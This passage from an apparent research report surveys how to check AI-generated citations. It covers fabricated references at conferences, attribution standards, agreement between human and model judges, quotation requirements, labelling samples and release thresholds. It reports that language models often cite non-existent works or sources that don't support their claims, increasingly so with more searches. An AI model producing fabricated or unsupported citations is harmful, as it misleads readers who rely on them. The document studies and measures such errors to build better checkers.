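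Both also suggest that 2% is too high a base rate for many collections of papers. At arXiv's rate of 0.39%, Gemini 2.5 Pro would flag about 517 of 10,000 references, and only 19 of them would be fabricated.

Fabricated references can also get into the databases. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. Their own check accepted a title if several papers cited it consistently, so it could accept a fabricated title that authors had copied from one another. A stricter filter would require a record from a publisher, library or repository.

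### What conferences learned from screening

ICLR (2026) described non-existent references as relatively straightforward to detect, but its automated system had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references to non-English papers when authors had translated the titles into English. Area chairs reviewed the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people reviewed each affected paper. ICLR rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references and let authors appeal.

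False alarms add up over a reference list. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of real references, and these errors are independent, 87% of papers with 40 real references would get at least one flag. A conference that automatically rejected flagged papers would then reject most of its honest authors.

ICLR rejected papers for references that didn't exist or had "egregiously incorrect" details. Kim and colleagues consider this definition broader than ICML's. But ICML's rules also cover added authors and invented venues, and ICML says they follow ICLR's guidance, so the two conferences may have meant much the same thing. ICML asked area chairs to report a paper only if they saw two hallucinated references, or one along with other signs of careless AI use. If they saw a single bad reference and had no other concerns, they were to alert the authors.

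The computational linguistics conference ACL ran its automated check later, on the final versions of accepted papers. The check found over 100 papers that cited non-existent works, in addition to the many cases reviewers had caught during peer review. Senior organisers confirmed the flagged references by hand, and ACL rejected the papers, even though some authors had probably made travel plans. It later decided that the papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process. An earlier check would have found the same references before reviewers spent time on the papers.

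## Checking that a source supports the claim

A source can exist and be cited correctly in every detail, yet not support the claim. To check support, a checker needs the text of the source as well as its database record, and a criterion for how closely the claim must match that text.

### One claim and five possible sources

Suppose a draft states that twenty-minute naps reduce medication errors among night-shift nurses. It might cite any of these invented studies:

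| What the study reports | How the claim relates to it |
|---|---|
| Researchers randomly assigned night-shift nurses at twelve hospitals to a 20-minute nap or no nap, and the nap group made fewer medication errors | Full support |
| At one hospital, night-shift nurses who chose to nap for 20 minutes made fewer medication errors | The claim overstates the finding |
| Researchers ran the twelve-hospital trial with the same result, but the paper doesn't give the length of the nap | The claim adds a detail |
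| A 20-minute nap made night-shift nurses more alert, and nobody counted errors | Right topic, wrong finding |
| Nurses assigned to a 20-minute nap made more medication errors than the others | Contradiction |

The alertness study and the contradictory study fail under any sensible criterion. The one-hospital study and the trial with no nap length are borderline. A newspaper editor might accept the one-hospital study, but a medical journal's editor would object that nurses who choose to nap may differ from those who don't.

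These problems also need different fixes. Narrowing the claim would fix the overstatement and the added detail. The alertness study has to be replaced with another source, and the contradiction calls for reconsidering the claim itself. If a checker returns only "pass" or "fail", the developer can't tell which fix is needed.

### "According to the source"

Much of the research on citations builds on a standard called "attributable to identified sources", which Rashkin and colleagues defined in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, summarise it in one line. A response y with evidence A scores 1 if a human reviewer would agree that y is true, given A, and 0 otherwise. The score for a longer answer is the average over its sentences:

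Attribution(y, A) = average of AIS(s, A) over all sentences s in y

If a reviewer accepts eight of ten sentences, the answer scores 0.8.

This standard measures only whether the source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. If a company history wrongly gives 1964 as the year a factory opened, a sentence that repeats the mistake and cites the history still scores 1. Wu and colleagues adopted this approach because medical experts may disagree about whether a claim is true, while a reader with the source open can at least see what the claim is based on.

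The formal definition relies on an idealised "generic speaker", and Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that any practical test has to relax this idealisation. The generic speaker then becomes whoever labels the data. A statistician and a general reader may give different answers about the one-hospital study, and the standard doesn't specify whose answer counts.

### Where people and models disagree

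*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human and GPT-4o judgments of whether a cited passage fully, partially or did not support a sentence. NIST assessors judged sentences that 45 systems had written in answer to 36 queries, checking each sentence against the first passage it cited. On 22 of the queries, the assessors worked without help, and their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. Chance would have produced about 34% agreement, so kappa was about 0.33.

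Most of the disagreement was about partial support. In 37% of all cases, either the assessor or GPT-4o chose "partial" and the other didn't. In only 7% did one choose full support and the other no support. If a developer treats both partial support and no support as failures, agreement on the same data rises to 74% and kappa to 0.47. GPT-4o was also more lenient. It chose "no support" in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the assessors.

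On the other 14 queries, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. They may have just followed its label, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the labels got better.

In the study, another person relabelled 537 cases on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed. Where the assessors had worked without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that models can be a reliable alternative to people. The result does show that the assessors' labels are an unreliable standard, but it comes from one person's view of contested cases, and that person often agreed with neither. The study didn't measure how often two people agree on ordinary cases.

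Some of the assessors' labels were clearly wrong. One assessor labeled a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles as fully supported, although the cited passage didn't support it. The researchers suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating security specialists as police or overlooking the end of a sentence.

### An easy criterion with a flaw in it

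Relevance should be easier to judge than support, since the source only has to be about the right thing. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, July 2026) introduces the Deep-Research Citation Benchmark, which tests both. It has one long report on 25 topics, with 624 pairs of claim and source. The researchers planted errors in about 60% of the claims, such as a wrong date, a reversed cause or a link to an unrelated page.

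One claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and cites an online calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant but doesn't support the claim, because it defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum.

Six models produced the first set of labels, and a person reviewed them all. The models disagreed with one another on 263 relevance decisions but only 115 support decisions, probably because the instructions for judging relevance also asked whether the page provided "supporting information for the claims". A model that followed this literally would label the calculus textbook irrelevant. The eight models that Leung and colleagues then tested all made similar judgments, marking 43% to 72% of sources as relevant, compared with 79% in the final labels.

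After correction for chance, the labelling models agreed to a similar degree on the two criteria, with an average kappa of 0.62 for relevance and 0.67 for support. But agreement should have been much higher on relevance than on support, and deleting one line from the instructions might improve agreement on relevance more than using a better model would.

On support, the eight judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the test can't rank them. F1 here combines the share of passed pairs that really are supported with the share of supported pairs that pass. Judges with similar scores can make opposite errors, as the counts implied by the published rates show:

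| Judge | F1 | Unsupported pairs flagged, of 509 | Supported pairs flagged, of 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 438 (86%) | 21 (18%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 497 (98%) | 54 (47%) |

GPT-OSS-120B errs mainly by rejecting good citations, which Leung and colleagues conclude is the judges' main fault. But GPT-5.4-mini more often accepted bad citations, with 71 misses and 21 false alarms. A developer who wants to stop bad citations would prefer GPT-OSS-120B, while one who has to pay people to review every flag would prefer GPT-5.4-mini.

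Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 on support, but it was also one of the six models that produced the labels. On the disputed cases, where the human reviewer decided, its score fell from 0.75 to 0.67, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose to 0.78. The study had only one reviewer, so it can't show how often people would agree. About 40% of the claims were unaltered, yet only 18% of the pairs counted as supported, which suggests that the planted errors weren't the only ones.

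### More searches and less support

Leung and colleagues took their method from *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 14 models wrote research reports with web citations. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its sources were relevant, but only 48% supported the claims they were cited for. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of support, at 77%.

The researchers then varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make for each report. These are the shares of citations that supported their claims:

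| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 fell by 62 points and Claude by only 22. Relevance stayed above 92%, so a filter that checked only links and topics would have shown no decline. The relevance judge received at most 5,000 characters of each source, which is often enough to identify a topic.

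Onweller and colleagues think the models had trouble tracking facts across so many sources. The study's method of matching claims to citations may also have contributed. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. An agent that searches more may write longer passages, and some sentences would then fail because they were checked against a source that wasn't meant to support them.

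Some of the figures also seem to come from few citations, as Claude's results at ten calls are consistent with a sample of just 39. GPT-5.4's decline is too steep for small samples to explain, but Claude's is less certain. A judge that was equally strict throughout wouldn't explain either decline. A judge as strict as GPT-OSS-120B would pass only about 53% of good citations, but this one passed about 80% of all citations when the agents made two calls.

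### Checks by doctors and lawyers

SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues built for medical answers, splits an answer into statements and has GPT-4 compare each one with every source the answer cites. A statement passes if at least one source supports it. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained something their sources didn't support. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources didn't support about 30% of individual statements.

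In the 2024 version, three doctors checked 284 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, while two doctors agreed 85% of the time on average. That comparison favours GPT-4 a little, because a majority verdict is steadier than one doctor's. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors 81%, 85% and 88% of the time, so it did about as well as another doctor would. Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that it had flagged in answers from GPT-4 with web search, and confirmed 105.

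Support also depended on the type of question. When GPT-4 with web search answered questions based on the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, nearly 80% of its answers were fully supported, compared with about 30% for questions from a Reddit forum. Wu and colleagues note that the forum questions were more open-ended and often needed several sources. Checking each source separately may also lower the forum figure, since a statement that combines two sources can fail the check when neither source fully supports it alone.

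*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a legal AI system that drafts an answer and then audits each claim against the passage it cites. The same model does both, but it audits without access to the reasoning behind the draft. It labels each claim supported, partially supported, unsupported or miscited.

Two law-trained annotators labelled 148 claims without seeing the audit's verdicts. They agreed on 131 of them (kappa 0.85), and the researchers scored the audit on those 131. If every label except "supported" counts as a flag, 80% of the claims the audit flagged were also flagged by the annotators, and it caught 88% of the claims they flagged. But it chose the same label as the annotators only 46% of the time (kappa 0.28). A lawyer could use the audit's flags to decide which claims to reread, but shouldn't rely on its labels to tell what is wrong with them.

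The detection rate would probably be lower in ordinary use. The researchers sampled 37 claims for each of the audit's four labels, so three-quarters of the sample had flags. Their figures imply that the audit passed 35 of the 131 claims, and that 11 of those 35 (31%) lacked full support. Suppose the audit normally passes 800 of every 1,000 claims and flags 200. If 31% of the passed claims lack full support, it misses about 250. If 80% of the flags are right, it catches 160, for a detection rate of 39%. An estimate from 35 claims is rough, but anyone who plans to skip the claims that pass should first measure how many of them lack full support.

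Claims that something is absent are particularly hard to check. In one example, the answer states that a contract doesn't address ownership of intellectual property and cites a clause about revenue sharing. The audit counted this as unsupported because the clause concerns something else. But no single clause can show that a contract omits a subject. A checker would need the whole contract, and the criterion would have to specify what such a claim should cite.

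The researchers don't use the audit to decide what the system releases, because when they required 95% of an answer's claims to pass, most drafts went through several rewrites and got worse. The share of answers that were correct and cited only retrieved passages fell from 71% to 48%.

### What a quotation requirement settles

A developer can make part of the check mechanical by requiring a quotation for every claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and the relevant sections of four medical guidelines. The models had to follow each claim with words copied from a guideline. A program checked that the words appeared in the guideline, allowing for small differences in formatting. A model then judged whether the quotation on its own supported every part of the claim.

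| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | Claims with full support after a search for more quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The first column has a very clear criterion, since everyone can agree on whether a string of words appears in a document. But it shows little about whether the source supports the claim, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly equal scores in that column and differ by 38 points in the next.

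Most of the claims that failed added details that were not in the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the passage it quoted mentioned only the aspirin and the dose. Of the 401 claims by Claude Opus 5 that failed, 347 failed in this way. Most of the others stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline did, or applied it to more patients.

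People found these judgements fairly easy. Two annotators labelled 70 cases and agreed with a kappa of 0.85, and the model judge's kappa with each of them was 0.86 and 0.81. Agreement was much higher than at TREC, perhaps because the annotators read a short quotation instead of a whole passage and had a rule that every point needed support. But both annotators helped write the paper, which may have helped them apply the rule the same way.

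The last column separates claims with incomplete quotations from claims that the guideline doesn't support. Zhang and colleagues had the judge search the guideline sections that each model had read for quotations covering the unsupported details. This raised Claude Opus 5's score from 37.1% to 85.1%, so most of its apparent failures were claims that the guideline supported but the model had quoted too briefly. The higher score may be somewhat too high, because the same model found the extra quotations and decided whether to accept them. Explicitly telling the models that a quotation must support every point helped most of them but didn't close the gap.

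A developer has to choose which column to use. If a clinician will read only the quotation, a claim that goes beyond it fails even if the next paragraph of the guideline supports it. If the filter's job is to stop unfounded advice, it should compare the claim with the whole section.

Showing the judge the whole section of the source also protects against quotations that mislead out of context. Suppose a report says "The inspectors rejected the view that the factory is safe", and a model quotes "the factory is safe". The words are in the report, and a judge that sees only the quotation will accept the claim.

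### Mentioning a subject and studying it

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand what role a subject plays in an article. The test used 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. An earlier review had classified 18 as substantially about the plume and 84 as mentioning it in passing. Three tools read and classified all 102 articles and supplied a quotation from each.

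| Tool | Word-for-word quotations | Passing mentions classed as substantial | Kappa with the earlier review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100 of 100 | 79% | 0.09 |
| NotebookLM | 94 of 101 | 77% | 0.09 |
| Claude Code | 101 of 101 | 40% | 0.34 |

All three tools recognised the 18 substantial articles, so their threshold for "substantial" may have been lower than the reviewers'. The study compared the tools with a single set of human labels, so it doesn't show how often experts would disagree about whether an article is substantial.

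This confusion matters because an article that mentions the plume in its introduction is often repeating someone else's finding. Such an article can pass the "according to the source" test without adding any evidence. Ten such articles may look like ten independent sources when they all rely on the same one. A criterion for references should therefore state whether the source must have made the finding itself.

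The tools also wrote summaries of the whole literature. They were instructed to describe something as a consensus only if the articles demonstrated it, but one summary claimed "absolute consensus" anyway. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written which summary, gave average accuracy scores of 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5 but disagreed about which summary was best overall.

The experts found errors that a check of the quotations would have missed. One summary described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the articles do too, but the 1968 paper that first explained the mechanism describes the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer. A checker that compared the summary with those articles would have found support for the mistake.

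## Testing the checker against human judgement

The detection rates in the earlier sections come from other people's generators, documents and criteria. To find out how a filter performs on their own outputs, developers need people to label some of them, including some that the filter passed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes transaction agents in commercial use whose checker reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, so reviewing only flagged outputs would have missed all of them.

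### Labelling a sample

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 factual answers, flags 140 and passes 860. The developer draws a random sample from each group. Two people independently label every sampled answer without seeing the filter's verdict, which could sway them.

| Filter's verdict | Answers | Labelled | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 860 | 300 | 8 | 23 |
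| Flagged | 140 | 100 | 69 | 97 |

The two samples cover different shares of their groups, so the developer has to scale each one up before combining them. That gives about 120 wrong answers, of which the filter flagged 97, for a detection rate of 81%. The filter also flagged about 43 of the 880 correct answers, for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Pooling the 400 labels without scaling them would give a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

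The estimated detection rate is still rough because it depends on only eight misses. The true share of errors among passed answers could plausibly be from 1.2% to 5.2%, which puts the detection rate between about 68% and 91%. Labelling more passed answers would narrow this range much more than labelling the remaining 40 flagged ones.

The developer should keep both people's labels, even if a third person later breaks ties. If both people judge that 8 of the passed answers should have failed, and they disagree about another 12, the sample contains between 8 and 20 misses. Reporting both numbers shows how much the result depends on how people read the criterion. Some disagreements will be mistakes that the labellers can fix after discussing them.

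Sometimes the labellers find no misses. If a share p of the passed outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So even if a sample of 300 contains no errors, about 1% of the passed outputs could still be wrong. That 1% could be a large share of all the errors. If the filter caught 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and passed the other 990, it may have missed another 10, which would make its detection rate 50%.

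### Estimating the error rate from the flag rate

Labelling a new sample every week is expensive, so a developer may want to estimate later error rates from the flag rate alone. The flag rate includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If E is the true error rate, D the detection rate and A the share of correct outputs that the filter flags, then

flag rate = D × E + A × (1 − E)

and solving for E gives

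E = (flag rate − A) / (D − A)

If a checker flags 14% of outputs, catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones, the estimated error rate is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 12%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the detection and false-alarm rates from a human-labelled sample and adds a confidence interval.

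The interval matters because the correction becomes unstable when the detection rate (D) is close to the false-alarm rate (A), as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. In the example, raising or lowering the false-alarm rate by one percentage point moves the estimate to between 11% and 13%. For a weak checker with 30% detection and 12% false alarms, the same change moves it to between 6% and 16%.

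Rare errors are also hard to estimate this way. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often different reviewers' comments on a paper were similar. The model that compared the comments had wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. If it called fewer than 3.2% of a new set similar, the formula gave a negative number and the researchers reported zero. With only three false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from under 1% to 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their confidence intervals.

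The formula also assumes that D and A haven't changed since people measured them. *Variation in Verification* found that checkers tend to catch a smaller share of a stronger generator's errors. Suppose a developer upgrades the generator, the flag rate falls to 8%, and the detection rate falls unnoticed from 80% to 40%. The old rates would give an estimated error rate of 4%, but the true rate would be 8.6%. Having people check a new sample of passed outputs would reveal the problem.

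### What happens to grey cases

The correction assumes that every output has one true label. In the first section's example of 1,000 summary sentences, 800 were sound, 100 were wrong and 100 were grey. The filter flagged 40 of the sound sentences, 80 of the wrong ones and 20 of the grey ones, or 14% of the total. A developer who measures the checker only on clear cases will find that it catches 80% of wrong sentences and flags 5% of sound ones, so the formula gives an error rate of 12%. But the true rate is 10% if grey sentences count as sound and 20% if they count as wrong.

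When the test sample includes grey sentences, the formula works under either definition. Under the lenient definition, the detection rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 6.7%, so the estimate is 10%. Under the strict definition, the detection rate is 50% and the false alarm rate is 5%, so the estimate is 20%. The developer still has to choose a definition, even with more labels.

Many public test sets contain grey cases without marking them. Seo and colleagues, who found that about 16% of their 1,749 items were ambiguous or mislabelled, also measured what happened when they removed the ambiguous items and corrected the wrong labels. They scored nine checkers by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements. These are five of the nine, with the share of the 159 ambiguous items that each one accepted as supported:

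| Checker | Score and rank before cleaning | Score and rank after cleaning | Ambiguous items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 56% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 56% |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 (8th) | 78.1 (8th) | 87% |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth, although the method used to clean the labels may have contributed. People reviewed an item only if at least one of four general-purpose models had produced a convincing argument against its label, so any wrong label that only a specialised checker like MiniCheck would have detected stayed in the test. The researchers left the four models out of the ranking, but several of the remaining checkers are closely related to them.

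The same selection explains a result that Seo and colleagues call unintuitive. The small Llama 3.1 8B beat o1 by 13.5 to 9.4 on the ambiguous items when scored against their original labels. These items were classed as ambiguous partly because strong models had rejected those labels, so other strong models were likely to score badly on them.

Removing ambiguous items from a test makes it easier to see whether a checker makes plain mistakes, but it hides differences in how checkers handle those items, which users will notice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 had nearly equal scores once the ambiguous items were removed. Going by the figures in the table, though, o1 would release about 86 of every 100 ambiguous sentences and Claude about 56. A developer who tested only on clean items would also miss part of the effect of changing a prompt. Adding nine worked examples to o1's prompt raised its score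 on the clean items to 88.7, but it also lowered the share of ambiguous items it accepted from 86% to 60%.

Seo and colleagues also call for more testing on ambiguous cases. A developer should therefore keep such cases in the test set and report results on them separately.

### Letting people accept more than one answer

Even one person's label can hide ambiguity. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater finds more than one answer reasonable. In a forced choice, the rater has to pick one. With what the researchers call a response set, the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable, and so could mark "sales fell sharply" as both acceptable and unacceptable.

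A reader's forced choice doesn't reveal their response set, which is all the answers they find reasonable. Suppose six of ten readers call a sentence acceptable and four call it unacceptable. Each reader may have seen only one reasonable answer, in which case four readers think "unacceptable" is reasonable. Or the six may have found both answers reasonable and happened to pick the lenient one, in which case all ten do. An editor who wants to hold back any sentence that most readers could reasonably reject would release this one in the first case and hold it back in the second.

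This affects which checker looks best, because models resolve such doubts differently. The researchers tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They ranked the models by agreement with people's forced choices, and by how often the models' response sets would lead to the same decision to allow or block an item as people's response sets. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh. But Mistral Small's decisions were the most consistent with people's, and Claude's consistency was 30% worse.

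The human response sets in this comparison are partly hypothetical. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how often people would also have accepted the other answer. They based the range on the models' behaviour. The results therefore show how much a ranking could change, but measuring the actual change would require asking people for response sets. On some tasks, both methods chose the same model.

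The simplest remedy is to add a third option, such as "both readings are reasonable", and tell raters when to use it. If people have already labelled a large set by forced choice, the developer can have raters answer a small part of it both with and without the third option. In the simulations, 100 items answered both ways were enough to choose a checker almost as well as with complete response sets. If only forced choices are available, it helps to compare the full split of human votes with the checker's instead of using the majority vote. All of these take more effort from raters or developers, but they let whoever uses the filter decide how to treat grey cases.

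### How many human labels a model can save

A model can judge thousands of outputs for the price of a few expert labels, so developers want to replace most of the labels with model judgements. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much labelling this can save when the aim is to measure a generator's average score.

The standard method uses a few human labels to correct many model verdicts. Suppose a model judge marks 90% of 10,000 answers as correct. On a separate random sample of 200 answers, it marks 91% as correct, while people mark 86%. The judge overestimated accuracy by five points on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 85%. Unlike the flag-rate formula, this method doesn't assume that the judge's error rates are the same as they were for another generator, because the 200 labels are for the same generator's answers.

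The judge's usefulness depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited free verdicts, the human labels become as informative as a larger number of labels used alone, by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the generator's answers are. Even perfect use of the judge can then at most double the effective number of human labels, so 500 labels with the judge are worth no more than 1,000 without it.

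The proof assumes that answers and verdicts are either right or wrong, the human labels are correct, the samples are random, and the method is unbiased (its estimates are correct on average). The researchers proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for this correction method.

An example shows why a judge that is usually right can still save few labels. Suppose a generator gets 90 of every 100 answers right, and the judge makes ten mistakes on them. The value of 500 human labels depends on which mistakes the judge makes:

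| The judge's ten mistakes | What 500 human labels are worth with the judge |
|---|---|
| It passes all ten wrong answers | 500 |
| It passes five wrong answers and flags five correct ones | about 620 |
| It flags every wrong answer and ten correct ones | 900 |

The first judge passes everything, so its verdicts tell the developer nothing.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In theory, a judge that is more accurate than the generator can exceed this limit. If it makes half as many mistakes, the maximum factor is four, but the actual factor can be much lower. The filter in the running example has a factor of only 1.97, although it is right on 93% of answers and the generator is right on 88%.

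The limit matters less if checking is much easier than answering, as when the checker has a database that the generator lacked. It also applies only to measuring an average, so a checker that saves few labels can still be a good filter. The limit applies to cheap human labels too, so crowdworkers who are less accurate than the generator can't save many expert labels.

### Planted errors and errors from real use

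A developer can plant errors instead of searching for them. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives the reasons for doing so: natural errors are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models and are expensive to label. A developer who changes 1962 to 1964 in a correct sentence knows where the error is and can make many more like it.

*HalluPeer* (2026) shows how much work it takes to find natural errors. Two experts compared 1,161 real peer reviews with the papers under review and found 20 hallucinations, or 1.7 per 100 reviews. They didn't see any detector's output, so their sample wasn't limited to errors that detectors find easily. But 20 errors are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. If a checker caught 16 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

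Planted errors can be much easier to catch than natural ones. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that measure how similar an answer's meaning is to its source. Their false-alarm rate was 0% on a test whose wrong answers were swapped in from other questions, but 100% on HaluEval, whose errors are mostly subtle changes in wording or inference. A swapped answer is usually about something else, so measuring similarity is enough to catch it. HaluEval is an imperfect example of natural errors, though, because ChatGPT wrote many of its errors on request.

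Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, place such cases in a category between natural and synthetic errors. They argue that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the test, because how researchers obtain the errors determines which clues a detector can use.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) tested both kinds of error on a system that answers questions from databases. Venkat and Anjali planted failures in correct answers to see whether each of the system's checks caught the kind it was built for. They also measured how well the overall confidence score separated the system's real answers into right and wrong. A correct answer outscored a wrong one only about 62% of the time, where chance is 50%, and the system withheld 35.7% of the correct answers.

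Tests that plant only the failures a check was built to catch can't show how it handles errors that nobody anticipated. According to Venkat and Anjali, a model that answers questions from a database rarely invents a number; its errors come from choosing the wrong column or definition. In their example, someone asks how many sites in a state hold a chemical. The system counts the rows that name the state and returns 2. The correct answer is 213, but the organisation stopped filling in the state column years ago. Because the 2 matches the database, a checker would need information about how the organisation keeps its records to catch the error.

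Planted errors are still useful for testing whether a checker can catch a particular fault, such as a changed date. A checker that misses obvious planted errors isn't ready for use. But the detection rate used in the flag-rate formula should be measured on natural errors, even if the developer can find only a few dozen.

### Agreement with models and with people

A developer can avoid most of the labelling by scoring the checker against a stronger model, but this hides any errors that both models miss. Suppose 100 outputs are wrong, and the checker and the stronger model catch the same 60. The checker's detection rate is 60%, but it would be measured as 100% against the stronger model's labels. The majority vote that mistook real papers for fabricated ones, in "Checking that a cited work exists", would have caused the same problem. Models can agree on a wrong answer, even though they disagree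 more on texts that divide people ("Writing down what counts as correct").

A test that includes human labels can still rely mostly on labels from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people scored 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model adjusted to match those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model.

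Agreement with people can mislead too. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliability (getting the same result repeatedly) from validity (measuring the intended thing). They argue that developers adopted model judges before establishing either. For example, a checker that always flags long sentences is perfectly reliable but doesn't measure whether those sentences are faithful.

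Their main example is SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings of summaries. Its annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated each from 1 to 5. Of three later studies of model judges, one gave its judge the original definition of fluency, one wrote a new definition and one gave none. The studies' rating scales included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and the judges saw summaries one at a time or in pairs. Even if a judge's scores correlated with the human ratings, that wouldn't show that both measured the same quality.

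Supporters of model judges can reply that human labels have the same faults. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *EuroExec* (2026), which favours human evaluation for open-ended tasks, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Chehbouni and colleagues accept much of this, citing a review of 20 years of human evaluation that found vague instructions and inconsistent definitions.

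The reply is a good argument against treating human labels as perfect, but it doesn't make the checker more valid. If two people agree on 80% of outputs and a checker agrees with each of them on 80%, the disagreements may come from an unclear criterion, or the checker may be making plain mistakes on outputs where the people agree. The developer can distinguish these cases by scoring the checker separately on the outputs where both people gave the same label. If it does badly there, it probably needs better evidence or a better model. If most of its apparent errors are on outputs where the people disagree, the developer should ask them what they interpreted differently and revise the criterion before getting a better checker.

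## Deciding what to release, hold back or send to a person

Many checkers return a score, such as a 7% chance that a sentence is wrong. The developer still has to decide what to do with that sentence, and the right choice depends on how much harm it would do if it were wrong.

### The release rule

Suppose a correct output is worth B to the person who receives it, a wrong one costs them C, and an output that the filter holds back is worth nothing. If the chance of error is p, releasing the output is worth (1 − p) × B − p × C on average. This is above zero when

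p < B / (B + C)

If C is nine times B, the developer should release an output only when its chance of error is below 10%. If B and C are equal, the limit is 50%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for grading models. For example, a test would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 90% confident. A correct answer would earn one point, a wrong one would lose nine, and "I don't know" would score zero.

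Holding an output back can also do harm, for example by leaving an allergy out of a medical summary. If H is the size of that harm, the limit becomes (B + H) / (B + C). When C is nine times B and H equals B, the limit rises from 10% to 20%. B, C and H differ between outputs, so one filter may need a stricter limit for drug doses than for the year a factory opened.

### When the score is misleading

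The rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the outputs with a 5% estimated chance of error are wrong. If 20% of them were wrong instead, a developer with a 10% limit would still release them all. With B at 1 and C at 9, every 100 of these outputs would bring 80 in benefit and 180 in harm.

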